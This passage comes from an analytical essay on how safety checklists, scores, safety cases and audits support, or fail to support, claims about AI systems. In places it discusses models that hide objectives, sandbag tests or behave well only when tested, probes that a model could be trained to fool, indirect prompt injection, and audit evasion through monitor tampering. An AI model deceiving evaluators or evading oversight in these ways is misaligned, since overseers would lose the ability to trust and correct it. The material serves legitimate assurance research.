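Here kappa is (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.53. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. If the assessors had each passed half the items, the same 85% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.70. The lower figure reflects how little they agreed about failures. The second assessor failed only 25 of the 40 items that the first failed.

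If each item has a right answer, disagreement proves that somebody made a mistake. In the example, at least 30 of the 400 marks must be wrong. Assessors who agree can still be wrong, since both can make the same mistake. The gates in Bhardwaj and colleagues' catalogue are programs that return the same verdict every time on the same files, yet they accepted 14 of 60 bad versions.

Qin and colleagues' results show a similar gap. They ran their judge three times on 116 logs and got a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.905. Alpha measures agreement, as kappa does, but works with more than two sets of marks. They also compared the scores with each benchmark's official verdict, which comes from testing the files that the agent saved. When one run had officially passed and another had failed, the passing run had the higher checklist score about 69% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with the 50%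 expected by chance.

We should expect some of that gap, because a run that fails at the last step deserves a fairly high score for progress. But the log also doesn't show everything that went wrong. People who read the logs rated the failing runs 7.88 out of 10 on average and the passing runs 8.86. When Qin and colleagues used a different model as the judge, its scores had a rank correlation of only 0.615 with the first judge's. Repeated scoring by one model mostly shows that the model is consistent, which doesn't make its scores correct.

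### Ways of combining items

A system that fails only the fatal item on a list of ten equally weighted items scores 90%. In a real example from Qin and colleagues, three runs of a spreadsheet task all failed the official test. According to the logs, they met three, five and nine of the nine requirements. When Qin and colleagues added the official verdict as a tenth item, the runs scored 30%, 50% and 90%. The 90% is a reasonable measure of how much work the agent did, but the file it saved was still unacceptable.

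The obvious response is to give the fatal item more weight. If it has weight w and the other nine have weight 1, a system that fails only the fatal item scores

9 / (9 + w)

To bring that down to 50%, w has to be 9. But then a system that passes the fatal item and fails everything else also scores 50%. In a weighted sum, passing other items can always partly offset a failure, and two very different systems can get the same total.

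A *veto item* avoids this. A system that fails it fails overall, and the score on the remaining items is only useful for comparing systems that passed. Car makers have a similar rule that any severity rating of 9 or 10 needs attention, even if the product of the ratings is low.

Some items are worth little on their own and should be scored as a group that passes only if every item holds. For example, a company that meets four of the five conditions for stopping the payment agent would score 80% on a simple count, but it might not be able to stop a payment.

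A strict rule produces more false failures. If a sound system has a 5% chance of wrongly failing each of ten items, and the errors are independent, it has about a 60% chance of passing all ten (0.95¹⁰). People who keep seeing good systems fail will want to loosen the items.

Bhardwaj and colleagues prove a more general version of this for two gates that must both accept the work. Adding a second gate can never increase false passes, because any bad work that gets through must also have passed the first. It can never reduce wrongful rejections either, because good work that the first gate rejects stays rejected. How much the second gate reduces false passes depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Two gates that each accept 20% of bad work would together accept 4% if their errors were independent, but 20% if they accepted the same bad work. Such overlap is a real risk when the same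 person or model wrote both gates.

Li and colleagues used a joint rule for their audit. They would call a result "confirmatory" only if it passed six checks, including that the edits reached the scoring program, that the model did better than a trivial baseline, and that somebody had tested every repair. None of their ten combinations of model and benchmark qualified. This was certain in advance, because two of the six checks were still proposals. The more useful result is the breakdown:

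- three combinations did not suit the method;
- three relied on a scoring program that nobody had validated;
- two failed a numerical check;
- two passed every check that was ready.

Each of these calls for a different next step, and a single total would have hidden that.

Combining items also requires deciding how to treat those the judge could not decide. Qin and colleagues divide the number of "yes" marks by the total number of "yes" and "no" marks, leaving out abstentions. Four passes and six abstentions therefore score 100%, so they also report the share of items that the judge could decide. Counting abstentions as failures would have separated passing runs from failing ones more sharply, but they rejected this because it treats missing evidence as evidence of failure.

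Leaving items out can do more damage than that. At one stage in Bhardwaj and colleagues' work, 84 of 233 altered versions had dropped out because the gates reported that they could not run. The false-pass rate looked perfect because it no longer included the hard cases.

### The same trials on 25 scales

Medicine has direct evidence of how much the choice of scale matters. Researchers who pool the results of clinical trials often score each trial for quality so they can give less weight to the bad ones or leave them out. *The Hazards of Scoring the Quality of Clinical Trials for Meta-analysis* (Jüni, Witschi and colleagues, 1999) applied 25 such scales to the same 17 trials, which compared two forms of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots after surgery.

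With six of the scales, the trials rated high quality found no advantage for the newer form, while those rated low quality did. Seven scales gave the opposite pattern. With the other twelve, quality made little difference. A reviewer who looked only at trials rated high quality could therefore have reached either conclusion, depending on which published scale they used.

Across the trials, the total scores had no significant association with the size of the drug's effect, but one component did. In trials where the people judging the outcome knew which drug the patient had received, the newer form's benefit looked about 35% larger on average, though the margin of error was wide. The total had mixed this important item with others that did not matter for this question. Jüni and colleagues recommended examining the relevant components individually instead of relying on a total.

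### SaferAI's scores for twelve safety frameworks

Stelling and colleagues' assessment of AI companies' safety frameworks is a good place to apply all this, because they published their marks in detail. These frameworks are the companies' policies for handling catastrophic risks from their models. Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, and they based their 65 criteria on practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

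The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them (which Stelling and colleagues call "treatment"), and governance. A company gets 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion, depending on how fully its framework covers the practice. Wording such as "we will" scores higher than "we may consider". The total is a weighted average, except that a company can sometimes get full credit for either of two practices that serve the same purpose.

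One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all 780 marks, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. This helps consistency, but no two people marked the same items independently, so there is no kappa. Readers can check each mark against the quotations and reasons given for it.

The median score was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also combined the best mark any company got on each criterion into a "peer ceiling", which came to 54%. Companies could therefore write much better frameworks by copying one another, though nobody has shown that one company could carry out all of the best-scoring practices at once. The ceiling was 75% for governance and only 39% for risk analysis. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance from older industries, while good methods for analysing AI risk may not exist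 yet.

Scores on individual criteria are more informative than the totals. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for having a procedure for deciding whether to go ahead with a model. Nine scored zero for committing to look for previously unknown kinds of risk. All twelve scored below 25% for defining, in terms an outsider could check, how much risk they would accept. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6%.

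The ranking depends partly on how the dimensions are combined. The first column below shows Stelling and colleagues' total. The second shows the average of their dimension scores without governance, and the third shows each company's lowest score on any dimension.

| Company | Published total | Average without governance | Weakest dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 29% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 33% | 28% |
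| G42 | 24% | 20% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 23% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 16% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 17% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 13% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 11% | 8% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 8% | 5% |

OpenAI overtakes Anthropic under either alternative. G42, whose framework SaferAI had helped to write, falls from third to fifth if governance is left out. xAI's total equals NVIDIA's even though xAI scored only 5% for reducing risks, the lowest of the twelve. A gap of one percentage point between two companies means very little, but every company scores low under every rule, and Cohere and Naver stay near the bottom.

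Other raters disagree about the order too. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, while the AI Lab Watch project gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues explain that they scored only explicit commitments in the frameworks, whereas others also counted things like safety research. Both rankings can be right about what they measure, but anyone writing a headline about which company is "safer" would have to choose between them.

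The criteria check whether a company has made a commitment, not how good the commitment is. A company could set its thresholds for dangerous capabilities too high to catch anything and still do well on the criterion for having thresholds. It could also hire auditors who lack the expertise or independence to find problems and still get credit for outside audits. Many of the criteria would therefore fail an evidence-replacement test, because the mark might stay the same if a useless threshold replaced a good one. Stelling and colleagues say that judging quality would require internal documents and data on whether the safeguards work.

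Anthropic, for example, scored 75% for external audit. In its framework, the company committed to an outside review about once a year, but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that the company had followed every step without checking whether the steps reduced the risk.

A plain yes/no count records even less. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists capability thresholds as present in nine companies' policies. This helps show what has become normal, but it counts a vague threshold the same as a precise one.

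Stelling and colleagues' graded scale can at least detect when a commitment gets weaker, and both xAI and Google DeepMind lost marks for this. In February 2025, xAI promised to have outside experts test its safeguards. By August, it said only that it "may" give outside testers and government agencies unredacted versions of its publications. An earlier Google DeepMind framework had a threshold for models that could substantially speed up AI research, with doubling the 2020–2024 pace as an example. The next version replaced the number with a reference to "historical rates".

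### Newer frameworks and ratings

Anthropic's 34% is for a policy the company has since replaced. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* dates the new version to 24 February 2026. Stelling and colleagues note that the new version removed the commitment to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic explained its reasons at length. They had already finished their assessment and did not score the new version.

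In the Future of Life Institute's more recent *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), experts grade companies on safety more broadly, including their frameworks. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, converts the letter grades to numbers, with an A worth 4 and an F worth 0. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely any model performs in use.

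The institute found that five leading companies had published fuller frameworks, but that these had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear authority to make decisions. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. Under a weighted average, a company could lose marks for dropping its commitment to pause and regain them all by describing its committees in more detail.

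## What claim about safety can a score support?

Suppose a system passes all ten items on a safety checklist. This is strong evidence that the system is acceptable if dangerous systems almost never pass all ten, but weak evidence if half of them do, however carefully the assessor marked each item. The value of a score therefore depends on how often dangerous systems would get the same result, which the score itself doesn't show.

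### From ticks to odds

Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Odds of 1 correspond to 50%, and odds of 99 to 99%. The rule is:

odds after a result = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio here is how much more probable a result is if the system is acceptable than if it is not. Suppose 95% of acceptable systems and 60% of unacceptable ones pass an item. A pass then multiplies the odds that the system is acceptable by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.58. A fail multiplies them by 0.05/0.40, or 1/8.

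Now suppose every item on the list has these pass rates. If the results are independent, both among acceptable systems and among unacceptable ones, the ratios simply multiply. Starting from even odds:

| Result | Odds | Probability that the system is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | 1.58 | 61% |
| One fail | 0.125 | 11% |
| Ten independent passes | 99 | 99% |
| Nine passes and one fail, all independent | 7.8 | 89% |
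| Eight passes and two fails, all independent | 0.62 | 38% |
| Ten passes that all reflect one underlying fact | 1.58 | 61% |
| Ten independent passes, when coaching lets 93% of unacceptable systems pass each item | 1.24 | 55% |

A system that scores 80% on this list is probably unacceptable. The starting odds matter too. If only one system in ten were acceptable to begin with, the probability that a system with ten independent passes is acceptable would be 92% instead of 99%.

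Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. *Bayesian Evidence Fusion for Uncertainty Quantification of AI Agents* (2026) uses this form to estimate whether an AI agent has succeeded at a task, based on signs of the agent's uncertainty and feedback from its tools. Checklist results can be added up in the same way if the items are independent. In the example, using logarithms to base 2, each pass adds 0.66 and each fail subtracts 3, and the total is a fair measure of the evidence. Weights based on how important topics seem, including equal weights for four topics that seem equally important, don't measure evidence in this way.

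### When a fail counts for more than a pass

In the example, one fail cancels about four and a half passes. Acceptable systems rarely fail the item, so a fail is strong evidence that a system is unacceptable. A pass is weaker evidence that a system is acceptable, because unacceptable systems often pass too. Many compliance items are probably like this, because the people who write them want every acceptable system to pass.

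Passing a hard test can be weak evidence of safety if most acceptable models fail it too. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives an invented example of red-teaming, in which experts try to make a model do something harmful. If the experts succeed against 90% of dangerous models and only 10% of acceptable ones, withstanding the attacks multiplies the odds that a model is acceptable by 9. If they also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, it multiplies those odds by only 1.5. Reports of red-teaming often give the attacks' success rate, but that rate could be 90% in both cases, so it can't distinguish between them.

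Kaur also applies the rule to benchmarks that send a model harmful requests and count the harmful replies. One of these, AdvBench, has 520 prompts. The table compares a model whose rate of harmful replies is too high with an acceptable model whose rate is half that. It shows how the odds that the tested model is the acceptable one change.

| Harm rate, unacceptable model | Harm rate, acceptable model | No harmful replies in 520 | One harmful reply in 520 |
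|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | multiplied by 13.7 | multiplied by 6.8 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | multiplied by 1.30 | divided by 1.54 |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | multiplied by 1.03 | divided by 1.95 |

Kaur points out that at a 1% harm rate, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single harmful reply. But both results favour the acceptable model, since the unacceptable one would be expected to give about five harmful replies. The unacceptable model's harm rate must be between about 0.13% and 0.27% for a single harmful reply to count against the tested model and still be weaker evidence than a clean result. For rarer harms, a clean result is very weak evidence.

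Testers can prove that a model is capable of a harm by reproducing a harmful reply, but no number of clean replies can rule that capability out.

How much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose releasing an unacceptable system would be 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying an acceptable one. Release then makes sense only if the odds that the system is acceptable are at least 100 to 1, so even the ten independent passes in the first table would fall just short. Starting from even odds, Kaur's benchmark would need 915 clean prompts to reach that threshold if unacceptable systems fail on 1% of prompts and acceptable ones on 0.5%, but 92,097 if those rates are 0.01% and 0.005%.

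### Ten ticks from one fact

If ten items are independent and 60% of unacceptable systems pass each one, only 0.6% of unacceptable systems pass all ten. But if an assessor marks all ten from the same policy document, and any company with a well-written document passes them all, 60% of unacceptable systems pass all ten. Three independent passes, which give 80%, would be better evidence than these ten.

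Most real lists fall somewhere in between. Benchmark prompts, for example, often come in families based on the same template, and a model that refuses one is likely to refuse the rest. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics, where *m* is the average size of a family and *ρ* is the correlation within it:

effective number of prompts = number of prompts / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1 within each family, the 520 prompts provide about as much evidence as 153 independent ones. A clean result would then multiply the odds that the harm rate is 0.5% rather than 1% by roughly 2 instead of 14. Kaur warns that using the corrected number this way is only approximate, but the loss of evidence is clearly large.

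The value of a new checklist item depends on how many of the bad systems that passed every earlier item would fail this one. If hardly any would, the item makes the list longer without adding much evidence.

### How often do bad systems pass?

The 60% in the example is the figure assessors are least likely to know. They can estimate how often good systems pass by trying the list on systems they trust. To estimate how often bad systems pass, they need systems they know are bad. Bhardwaj and colleagues could measure this rate because they had damaged the work themselves, and 14 of their last 60 bad versions passed.

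For red-teaming, Kaur recommends a "positive control", a model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur says that AI laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests catch them. The control may also be easier to catch than the model being assessed, especially if that model can recognise a test and behave well during it.

Without this figure, a calculation can be badly wrong. An assessor who didn't know about the coaching in the first table would report 99% instead of 55% from the same ticks.

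### Where a checklist fits in a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain's offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform, according to *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022). The argument divides a broad claim into narrower ones until each is narrow enough for evidence to support.

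For the agent that pays suppliers, the top claim might be that it will not lose money the company can't recover. One sub-claim is that staff can always stop a wrong payment within ten minutes. Another is that the bank holds every payment for that long.

A checklist can supply evidence for a sub-claim. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) draws on long experience with aircraft and other critical systems. It separates the "measured" claim, which describes what the testers found, from the "useful" claim that people want to rely on. In the payment example, the measured claim is that the operator stopped the planted payment in last month's drill. The useful claim is that whoever is on duty will stop a real one. The argument needs a reason to infer the second from the first, such as evidence that the drill was realistic and that the night staff have the same training.

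*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example of an argument from test results. Two earlier versions of a language model have been in safe use for over a year, and the new version does at least as well on their safety benchmarks, so the argument concludes that the new version is safe too. That conclusion depends on how well the benchmarks represent the new version's use, which is easy to leave unchecked. If the new version can send emails and the earlier ones couldn't, equal scores don't show whether it will send them safely.

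A checklist can also be a list of doubts. Safety engineers call a reason to doubt part of the argument a *defeater*, and *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes three types:

- A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think the claim is false. For example, the bank sends payments to some countries at once, without the ten-minute hold.
- An *undermining* defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. Somebody may have warned the operator about the drill.
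- An *undercutting* defeater is a gap between the evidence and the claim. The drill took place on a weekday afternoon, and the claim also covers nights.

Engineers then try to answer each doubt. Some report the result as a "Baconian probability", such as 7|10 when they have resolved seven of ten doubts. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) cautions that this means "7 out of 10", not a 70% probability that the claim is true. One of the three remaining doubts could be fatal to the claim.

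Doubts also differ in how much they matter. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gives an example with invented probabilities, in which confidence in a claim depends on the product of the confidence in its parts. Answering one doubt raises confidence in the main claim by 0.08, and answering another by 0.03. A count of resolved doubts would give both the same weight.

### Reviewing the argument itself

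Reviewers can use a list of questions to check a whole safety case. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, did this for a published case in which Google DeepMind claimed that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. Google DeepMind argued that a model could do so only with both the stealth of a top human expert and enough awareness of its own situation, and gave test results as evidence that Gemini lacked these abilities.

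Six reviewers spent about a day a week for three months on the safety case. They asked for things that safety cases in other industries normally include, such as a definition of the harm, a description of the system and an account of where people would use it. They found that the case did not define "severe harm" or make clear whether "internal deployment" meant one team or the whole of Google. They also judged that it left several doubts unresolved, including whether the model might have deliberately done badly on the tests.

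The review also challenged the premise that severe harm requires great stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a bad software release sent millions of orders to the market within 45 minutes. Nobody was hiding anything in either case. Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but the damage from CrowdStrike's update was well above it. A misaligned model that could get one bad change accepted might not need much stealth to cause severe harm.

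Barrett and colleagues then weighed the test results by asking how much more likely they were if a claim was true than if it was false. They found "moderate" support for the claim that Gemini did not reliably show top human-level stealth on these tests, and "weak" support for the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use. They chose not to publish likelihood ratios because the numbers would have been highly subjective, the tests overlapped, and the main dispute was about whether the tests measured the right thing. The two reviewers who did the weighing thought that the exercise had made them examine the evidence properly, but that its output was not directly useful.

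The right way to use Bayes' rule on most checklists is probably to ask how a bad system would have done on the same items. Anyone can ask that, but few assessors will have good figures to put into the rule.

### Why "all items passed" is not enough

Even if every tick is correct, a passed checklist supports a safety claim only with a further premise:

1. None of the failures on the list is present.
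2. Any failure serious enough to make the system unacceptable is on the list.
3. Therefore, the system is acceptable.

Bloomfield and Rushby want safety cases to state premises like the second one explicitly, as "side-claims" that need their own support. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise says that a safety case's writers should answer doubts about whether they have left out any hazards.

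To see how much this premise matters, suppose that in the earlier example one in ten unacceptable systems has a fault the list doesn't cover, and passes each item 95% of the time, as acceptable systems do. Ten passes now give about a 90% chance that a system is acceptable, instead of 99%. Adding more items about the listed faults can never raise this above 91%, because systems with the unlisted fault will keep passing. Only an item that catches the missing fault can raise it further, and it is hard to know how many faults are missing.

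Aviation suggests that good engineering tends to fail in its safety requirements. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident to a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that the system met its requirements, and the failures were in the requirements themselves. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which the designers had not dealt with what would happen if a single sensor went wrong.

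Separate checklists can also miss a hazard that falls between them. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written for the US Department of Defense, describes a robot that goes through two reviews. Security testers look for familiar software flaws, and a safety board confirms that the mechanical parts are reliable. The robot passes both reviews, but neither considers that an attacker could display an image designed to make the robot misread its surroundings and move dangerously.

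### AI Assurance Levels

How much trust a finding deserves depends partly on what the assessor was allowed to see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for outside audits of leading AI companies. A higher level means more confidence in the auditor's conclusion. It does not mean the company is safer, since a thorough audit could find that its safeguards are terrible.

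| Level | Access and evidence | Errors that remain possible |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months testing one system from outside, with the option of turning off some safety filters; a few internal documents and interviews | Dangerous abilities that take skill to bring out; practices that differ from the documents; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months, with some access to the inner workings of key systems; training logs, incident records and interviews across departments; auditors repeat some of the company's own tests | Problems outside the areas sampled; undisclosed training runs; long-running concealment and sophisticated fraud |
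| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access to models and training data, continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring; collusion between several parties; compromised hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by several independent teams, with tamper-evident records, hardware tests and surprise inspections | Completely new methods of evasion; unknown weaknesses in well-studied cryptography |

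At AAL-1, auditors rely mostly on what the company tells them. A company that lied well could get the same result as an honest one, so a pass does little to distinguish them. The higher levels are valuable because they make it harder for a bad company to pass. SaferAI scored safety frameworks using only published documents, which is less access than even AAL-1 requires.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine the whole company. They describe four ways in which an audit can be right about the thing it examined and still give the wrong impression:

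- The auditor examines the company's main product, while a riskier model is in use internally.
- The company later changes the system's instructions, filters or tools, so the audited version is no longer the one in use.
- Each part is safe alone, but the parts are dangerous together. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm as part of an agent that takes many steps.
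- The public service is secure, but a thief could steal the model from a poorly protected internal server and run it without any safeguards.

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 at least $1 million, and AAL-3 or AAL-4 several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they thought AAL-1 was immediately achievable, but that AAL-3 would take until at least early 2027 and AAL-4 until late 2027.

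### Can tests show that something is absent?

Some safety claims are about what a model lacks, such as hidden objectives or a tendency to deceive. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that no test of a model's behaviour can verify these claims, however well designed. As with deceptive alignment, a model that hides an objective produces the same test record as a model without one. Both pass equally often, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and, by Bayes' rule, even a thousand passes would not change the odds that a model has a hidden objective.

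They accept behavioural tests as sufficient for finding out whether a model has a certain ability, or for measuring bias. Their concern is with laws and guidelines that call for evidence about hidden properties. They reviewed 21 such documents and compared the access each seemed to assume with the access outside evaluators usually get. The two did not fully match in any of the seven main cases. The comparison involves some judgement, and they checked only four of the 21 documents against the original legal text.

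They call a claim "fragile" if outsiders can't reproduce the check or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support it, though such a claim can still be true.

Seth and Sankarapu propose adding evidence from inside the model. One source is a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. They cite a study in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. At those rates, the absence of a flag would multiply the odds that a response is honest by about 20 to 99. But the rates come from test scenarios, and outside evaluators don't usually have the access needed to run a probe. Seth and Sankarapu also acknowledge that a developer could train a model to satisfy the probe without making it any safer. They therefore suggest a trial that combines probes with two other kinds of internal evidence, and they don't think the methods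 are ready to close the gap on their own.

They list three developments over the next two or three years that would make them substantially revise their view:

- Behavioural tests routinely catch hidden objectives before release, without evidence from inside the model.
- Trials show that the internal methods are no better than good behavioural tests at telling aligned models from cleverly misaligned ones.
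- Developers routinely support claims of absence with evidence about their processes, and oversight bodies accept it as sufficient.

The first is a fair test, although it would be hard to know how many hidden objectives the tests had missed. The second would count against their remedy but not against their main argument, since both kinds of evidence could be inadequate. The third is weak because regulators might accept poor evidence, which is the problem Seth and Sankarapu warn about.

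The main reply is that decision-makers rarely need proof, and partial evidence can still improve a decision. A deceptive model may not hide its deception perfectly. Suppose 95% of honest models pass a set of tests and only half of deceptive ones do. If the odds that a model is honest are 9 to 1 before the tests, a pass raises them to about 17 to 1, and a fail lowers them to 0.9 to 1. If releasing a deceptive model would be ten times as bad as a needless delay, release requires odds of at least 10 to 1, so the model should be released if it passes and held back if it fails. If it would be a hundred times as bad, a pass is not enough to justify release, but a fail is still worth knowing about.

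Seth and Sankarapu respond that this approach works for aircraft and medical devices partly because engineers understand how they fail and the conditions they operate in. Frontier AI does not yet have comparable limits on how it fails or where it is used. Their argument is therefore strongest when the possible harm is catastrophic and the model may be good at recognising tests. It is a much weaker objection to using behavioural tests in everyday decisions, which they don't oppose.

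### Marking a claim as unresolved

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system. Like Parris's checks for AI-written code, the method allows more than two marks. Every important claim is marked "supported", "refuted", "unresolved" or "not applicable". If nobody is monitoring for a certain kind of harm, a claim about that harm stays unresolved even when no sign of it has appeared. Nobody can approve full deployment while a claim tied to serious or irreversible harm is unresolved.

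The same applies when there are too few tests. Before testing, the assessors must decide what failure rate they can accept. They can mark the claim as supported only if the upper end of the margin of error is no higher than that rate. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 10% takes 29 independent trials without a failure. Showing that it is below 1% takes 299, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995.

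Srivastava's invented example is a customer service agent that can issue refunds. One claim is that a check outside the model blocks any refund above the limit, and a failure rate of up to 10% is acceptable. In 25 attempts to force such a refund, none goes through. But the true failure rate could be as high as 13.7%, so the claim stays unresolved. After the company adds a stronger control, an independent team makes 60 attempts, and none succeeds. The upper bound on the failure rate falls to 6%, which supports the claim for that version of the system.

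Assessors can still learn something from an "unresolved" result. If a bad system let through 10% of attempts and a good one 1%, 25 blocked attempts would multiply the odds that the system is good by about 11. By design, the rule gives no credit for evidence like this until it reaches a standard that the assessors set in advance, which makes it harder to lower the standard after seeing the result.

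Nobody has tested whether R-BED leads to better decisions, and Srivastava says a record can satisfy every rule and still describe an unsafe system if the tests were poor. In the example, the claim that the agent will never complete an unauthorised refund in real use is still unresolved after the second round of tests. The company may run the agent on 5% of customer requests for 30 days, with the new control in place, but can't yet deploy it to everyone.

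## Which failures does a checklist miss?

When an assessor marks a claim as "unresolved", readers can see that the question is open, but a failure that isn't on the list gets no mark, so they have no reason to ask about it. A list's *coverage* is the share of important failure modes it includes, and readers can't work it out from the ticks.

### Four kinds of omission

Two papers discuss failures that tests of AI systems tend to leave out. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that safety work is good at detecting shocking outputs but much worse at detecting failures that look like ordinary work. They draw on other people's research and don't estimate how common these failures are. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, reviewed 58 documents about *system integration audits* of AI, which examine how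 the parts of a system work with each other and with their surroundings. The aerospace industry has had similar audits since the 1960s.

Sometimes a checklist misses a failure because nobody has imagined it. A developer might once have assessed an AI assistant by checking that its summaries of documents were accurate and inoffensive. Then, in 2023, Greshake and colleagues showed that an attacker could hide instructions in a document and take control of an AI application that read it. Even a carefully written earlier checklist could have lacked an item for this attack, called indirect prompt injection. Kasneci and Kasneci see the attack as evidence that many AI systems can't reliably tell instructions from data.

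Taking items from past incidents doesn't solve this problem. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes a 1962 study of flood plains, where managers seemed to treat the floods they had recently experienced as the worst they needed to worry about. A list can include an entry for the unknown, and Davis and colleagues reproduce one from a study of aircraft development, "unanticipated outputs from unknown inputs". The entry is a sensible reminder, but nobody can write a rule for passing it.

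Other failures arise between parts that each pass their own checks. Davis and colleagues describe three places where this can happen, with examples from hospitals:

- between the components of one AI system, as when the software that sends patient records to a diagnostic model introduces formatting errors;
- between an AI system and its users, as when doctors use its recommendations to decide whom to treat first;
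- between AI systems, as when a language model summarises patient records and another model uses the summaries to predict risk.

Suppose the language model leaves a blood test out of a patient summary because the result was normal. A doctor would see nothing wrong with the summary. But the risk model may treat the test as never done, so its prediction could be wrong even though both models passed their checklists.

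The Browns Ferry nuclear reactor in Alabama had five emergency cooling systems, but their electrical cables ran so close together that a single fire damaged all five systems. Slovic and colleagues give this as an example of a "common-mode failure", in which supposedly independent systems fail together. An inspector could have ticked off each system without noticing how close together the cables were.

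AI assessments rarely examine whole systems. Davis and colleagues cite a finding by Rismani and colleagues that about 57% of measures for responsible AI apply to the model and only 3% to the full system. Davis and colleagues reviewed 58 documents chosen because they dealt with integration, yet many of these still treated the model's accuracy as the performance of the whole system. Only 10.3% assessed whether the parts were compatible, and only 8.6% assessed completeness, which could mean checking whether the audit covered all the settings in which people used the system. The literature search dates from November 2024, so practice may have improved since. In aerospace, auditors expect evidence at the same level as the fault, so a fault in the whole system calls for a test of the whole system, however many checklist items cover the model.

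Some failures build up over time, so a system can pass every item on the day of the assessment and become unsafe later. Kasneci and Kasneci give the example of an AI agent whose memory lasts between conversations. If the agent stores a false statement in one conversation, it may treat that statement as fact in the next. An assessor who reads the conversations separately may find nothing wrong with any of them.

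A checklist can also miss changes in the people who oversee a system. The operator who watches the payment agent might catch nine of ten planted errors in January but hardly look at the screen by June, after thousands of correct payments. Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "calibration debt" for the gap between how much people rely on a system and how much they should. They recommend repeating blind tests during normal use and testing whether a model's safety limits survive conversations of more than 50 turns.

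A checklist can also miss failures in an area it covers if an item tests only whether a safeguard exists. Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a person reviews an AI system's decisions without the time, evidence, expertise or authority to challenge them. Such an arrangement would still pass an item that requires human review of each decision. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest measuring how long reviewers spend on each case, how often they overrule the system, and how many planted errors they catch. The planted errors are probably the most useful measure, because a reviewer who approves almost everything may be working with an excellent system or may have stopped reading, and planted errors help show which.

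A better pass rule can fix an item that only checks whether something is present, and repeated tests can catch some of the failures that build up over time. Failures that nobody has imagined are harder to catch, because the people using the list would first have to suspect that it is incomplete.

### The car that won't start

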